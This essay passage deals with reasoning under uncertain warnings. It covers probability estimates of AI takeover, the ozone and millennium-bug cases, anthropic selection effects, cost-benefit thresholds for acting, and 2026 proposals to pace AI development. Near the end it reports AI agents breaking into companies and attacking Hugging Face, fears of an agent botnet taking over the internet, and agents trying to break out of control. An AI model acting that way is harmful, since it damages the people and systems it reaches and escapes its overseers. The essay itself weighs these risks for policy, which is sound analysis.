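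A dramatic AI failure would be hard to interpret. It would show that AI can do serious harm, but it might also frighten people into preventing something worse. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that there are fewer nuclear-armed states than he would have predicted in 1950. An AI system that stole a fortune and was caught could make a permanent loss of control less likely. The response of governments and companies over the following year would be better evidence about that risk than the theft.

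A forecaster can test whether his estimates are consistent before the outcome is known. Suppose he puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, and sees a 30% chance that some alarming sign will appear by 2031, which would raise his estimate to 40%. If the sign doesn't appear, he has to lower his estimate to about 11%, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average the 20% he believes now. If he would raise his estimate after seeing the sign but wouldn't lower it otherwise, his current estimate should already be higher.

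### A number, a range or neither

For the first claim, methods based on past cases give probabilities from 6% to 51% by 2100, while AI researchers expect the event well before then. For the third claim, two people who used the same three steps got 5% and 77% by 2070. These estimates cannot be combined into one reliable figure.

Forecasters have good reasons to decline to give a number. A made-up 20% looks like a measurement once a journalist repeats it without the forecaster's doubts. People's answers about extinction also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Carlsmith found that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already concerned.

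He gave numbers anyway, because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would tell readers even less. People who refuse to give a figure usually have one in mind. Someone who wouldn't fly on a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, but isn't at all worried about a machine takeover, presumably thinks a takeover is much less likely than 5%, and others can fairly ask why.

A range avoids some of the false precision if its author explains what it covers. Davidson published the assumptions behind his 5% and his 35%, so a reader who disagreed with one could change it and see the result. A range like this is worth giving for the claim that machines will surpass people, because there are past technologies to compare and trends to measure. Neither exists for the claim that machines will replace us as the dominant form of life. A range for that claim would have to be so wide that it might be better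 to list the steps replacement would require, say which one seems least likely, and leave the number out.

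## When should a warning be acted on, even if it may prove false?

A warning is harder to score than a weather forecast because people may act on it and prevent the event, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a dam will burst this winter at 80%, and the town drains the reservoir. The dam holds, so her Brier score is a poor 0.64. A colleague who put the chance at zero gets a perfect 0, though people might well have drowned if the town had listened to him.

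The engineer should have given two probabilities that the dam would fail, perhaps 80% if the reservoir stays full and 1% if the town drains it. Once the town drains the reservoir, the winter tests only the 1% estimate. To judge the 80% estimate, other engineers have to inspect the cracks or look at similar dams that nobody drained.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, a year after Lovelock called CFCs harmless, Mario Molina and Sherry Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later agreed to ban it.

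Countries have now phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, because weather also affects the hole. Kovac, in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, reports that extreme weather may be slowing the recovery. But the layer has been recovering since 2000 and should heal completely within a few decades, according to a WMO statement summarised in Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026).

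The disaster didn't happen, so the case for the warning depends on knowing what CFCs would have done. Scientists confirmed the chemistry with laboratory experiments and measurements of the air. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that production kept growing by 3% a year. In that world, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing between 2053 and 2058. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer across the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live. Companies might have given up CFCs for other reasons, so the real world might not have gone that far, but a government that waited to see the worst damage would have waited about eighty years to act.

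Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but they didn't predict the Antarctic hole because nobody yet knew about the reactions on icy clouds that produce it. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists behind the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Protocol to work so well and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics".

### The millennium bug

The benefit of heeding the warnings about the millennium bug is much harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read the year as 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and missile systems would fail. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs and checks, by a common estimate, and very little went wrong on the day.

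Programmers fixed real Y2K faults, and some of those they missed did harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave about 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin argued in "The Y2K Scare" (2005) that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small organisations that had prepared little also had few problems. He thought many organisations could simply have repaired whatever broke.

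Quiggin's comparison is good evidence but not conclusive. Less prepared countries often relied less on old computers, and they benefited from fixes that software suppliers made elsewhere. No country with banks and power stations like America's left them unrepaired, so the comparison can't show what would have happened there. Waiting was probably sensible for a school timetable but reckless for a nuclear power station, so the same warning could justify spending much more in one place than in another.

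### "They have always been wrong before"

Many sceptics conclude that warnings about AI will prove false because people have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay, compares predictions of an AI apocalypse with Christian ones and concludes that climate scientists deserve more trust than AI researchers, though it accepts that AI carries some risk.

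The sceptics are right that base rates matter. A reader who knows only that someone has predicted the end of the world should think the prediction very unlikely to come true. If 100 similar predictions have already failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1%. Only good, specific evidence should raise that figure much. A confident tone or a sense of urgency isn't evidence, because the earlier prophets had those too.

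How much past false alarms should count against a new warning depends on which predictions are similar to it. A preacher who calculates a date from scripture and a chemist who measures a reaction may both warn of disaster, but the preacher's failures are little reason to doubt the chemist. Victorian doctors wrongly worried that railway travel would drive passengers mad, but they did not predict that trains would kill everyone. Lists of false alarms also tend to leave out warnings that people regretted ignoring, such as those about tobacco. If a list includes every predicted disaster that didn't happen, it will also count the ozone warning as a false alarm, even though countries averted that disaster by phasing out the chemicals responsible.

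### Who would record the end of the world?

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies differently to the sceptics. If someone had correctly predicted human extinction, nobody would be alive to say so. People will therefore always find that every past prediction of extinction failed, even if some of those who made them were good forecasters.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large this selection effect could be. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happened in some past period, and let *Q* be the chance that humans would survive it. Given that humans are here now, the chance that their past contains the catastrophe is:

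*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If the chance of an eruption (*P*) is 50% and the chance that people survive it (*Q*) is 10%, then out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption and only 50 of those would still have people. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. Historians who averaged the records of these planets would put the risk at 9%, when it was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no historian would find one, however common they were.

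In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this doesn't show that people should raise their estimates, because long survival is evidence that the danger is low. Suppose that half of all planets have a 10% chance of a fatal eruption each century and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After twenty centuries, people survive on only 12% of the dangerous planets but on 98% of the safer ones. Someone who knows only that their own planet still has people should be about 89% sure that it is one of the safer ones.

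According to Thomas, the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate of eruptions over a long enough history is a fair guide to the true rate. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She would estimate the risk from the number of past eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for people on Earth to reach a different answer from the same facts. He admits that his argument depends on disputed ideas about how people should reason from their own existence.

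Thomas has the better argument about natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to estimate the natural risk of extinction. By Thomas's account of its figures, surviving for 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But the paper leaves out dangers that people create. We can learn very little about AI from having survived volcanoes for 200,000 years, because AI agents that can break into companies have existed for only a few months.

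The selection effect also disappears if people survive. When *Q* is 100%, the formula gives *P*, and the record is as reliable as any other. Machines that took everyone's jobs, permanently escaped control or ruled humanity would leave plenty of witnesses. Sceptics can therefore fairly say that all earlier predictions of such takeovers have failed so far.

### When is it worth acting?

People often have to act on a warning before they know whether it is true. For example, a fruit grower would lose £50,000 if frost killed her blossom, and she can prevent this by running heaters for £1,000. She should run them if the chance of frost is above 2%, because 2% of £50,000 is £1,000. Most of the time no frost will come and the fuel will be wasted, but over many years she will be better off.

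The general rule is to act when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the measure. The probability therefore has to be higher than *C* / (*L* × *s*). The table gives the threshold for a cost of 1 and a loss of 50.

| Share of the loss prevented | Act if the probability is above |
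|---|---|
| All of it | 2% |
| Half | 4% |
| A fifth | 10% |
| A twentieth | 40% |
| A fiftieth or less | Never worth it |

The table shows that whether a measure would work matters as much as the probability of the harm, though people who argue about warnings usually focus on the probability. Two people who both think a takeover has a 5% chance can disagree about a law because one expects the law to prevent half the harm and the other expects it to prevent almost none.

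Before applying the rule, the grower might do better to wait until midnight for a more accurate forecast, if she would still have time to light the heaters. With CFCs, waiting was harmful because the gases stay in the air for decades. The rule treats a loss of £50,000 as exactly 50 times as bad as a loss of £1,000. If £50,000 would ruin her, she should act at a lower probability. Human extinction would be a ruin of that kind, since nobody could recover from it.

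#### Can a huge loss justify anything?

If the imagined loss is large enough, the rule seems to justify any measure. Suppose a stranger says he will kill all eight billion people on Earth unless you give him £10. If you give him a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to do it, refusing has an expected loss of eight lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

The best reply is that nobody has grounds for choosing one in a billion over one in a trillion, or for thinking that the £10 would help. Another stranger could threaten to kill everyone if you *did* pay. Before asking for a costly measure, someone who gives a warning should therefore be able to explain, as Molina and Rowland could, how the disaster would happen and why the measure would prevent it.

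*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that nobody has probabilities good enough to use in the rule. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar cases. This is a strong argument against any law that would be justified if the probability of extinction were 5% but not if it were 4%. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk. Governments can look for measures that would be worth having at almost any probability, such as better security against hacking by AI agents, which has already happened to companies.

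#### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms do more harm than wasting fuel if they lead people to ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

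Later evidence is more reassuring. For "Cry Wolf Effect?" (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people said they took shelter, and people didn't know what the rate was. But people may not act in a storm as they say they do in a survey, so the death figures deserve at least as much weight.

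In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads with advice from a computer. Those who got many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. Reducing false alarms slightly made no clear difference, but adding the probability of freezing helped people make better decisions. If no disaster occurs, someone who warned that AI had a 10% chance of causing one can likewise expect to keep more trust than someone who said it would happen, because the first person said a disaster was unlikely.

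All of this research is about familiar dangers that do occur from time to time. Nobody knows how people would react to decades of false alarms about extinction.

#### Do distant fears crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or false information.

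That answers the objection as it applies to readers' worries, but parliaments have limited time and research funds have limited money, so they must set priorities. The rule also applies to present harms. A measure against biased hiring software may deserve priority because the harm is certain and the remedy is known to work, even though the possible loss is far smaller.

### Two proposals to slow AI development

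Two proposals from the summer and autumn of 2026 call for acting on a warning that may be false. They have similar names but call for different things.

#### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they want the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

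The letter does well under the rule because preparing to slow down costs far less than slowing down. Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that if governments and companies don't prepare, they will be unable to coordinate later or will have to use much worse methods. But tools prevent nothing unless someone uses them. Suppose the preparation costs 0.05 on the scale where the loss is 50. If it would prevent a fiftieth of the loss, after allowing for the chance that no government ever uses the tools, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. Opponents can also argue that governments might misuse tools for monitoring computers, which would add to the cost.

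#### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, but not stop. His reasons are that AI has started to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

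His plan has three parts:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to check that each side is complying.

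The evaluators are the easiest part to justify. Suppose they cost the industry $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the $300 billion in damage that a botnet would do. They would be worth paying for if the probability of such a botnet were above about 3%. The $1 billion and the tenth are invented, but the evaluators could cost several times as much and still be worth having if the danger is as near as Amodei thinks.

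Slowing down could do much more harm. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, so any delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, and a takeover would kill eight billion people. If the delay cut the risk of a takeover by a tenth, it would be worth it as long as the probability of a takeover without it was above 1.25%. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, that probability would have to exceed 12.5%.

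The case for slowing down depends on what companies would do with the time. Amodei says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks that today's models are a "gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but he is predicting a research breakthrough, and researchers' predictions about their own field have often been too optimistic.

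Slowing down also works badly if only some companies do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. If the careful companies slow down and a careless one takes the lead, the risk could rise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports keeping advanced chips from China. Withholding chips protects the lead that would make a slowdown safer, but it also gives China a reason to distrust an offer to slow down.

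The first reactions from governments were discouraging. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported the idea.

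In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from limits that hold its rivals back. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits and choose the evaluators.

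Amodei fears that a botnet could appear by about September 2027. If companies slow down and no botnet appears, his critics will say he was wrong and his supporters will say that people listened to him. The dispute could remain unsettled, like the one over the millennium bug. The evaluators could help prevent that by publishing how often AI agents try to break out and what stops them, much as scientists kept measuring chlorine in the air after governments banned CFCs.
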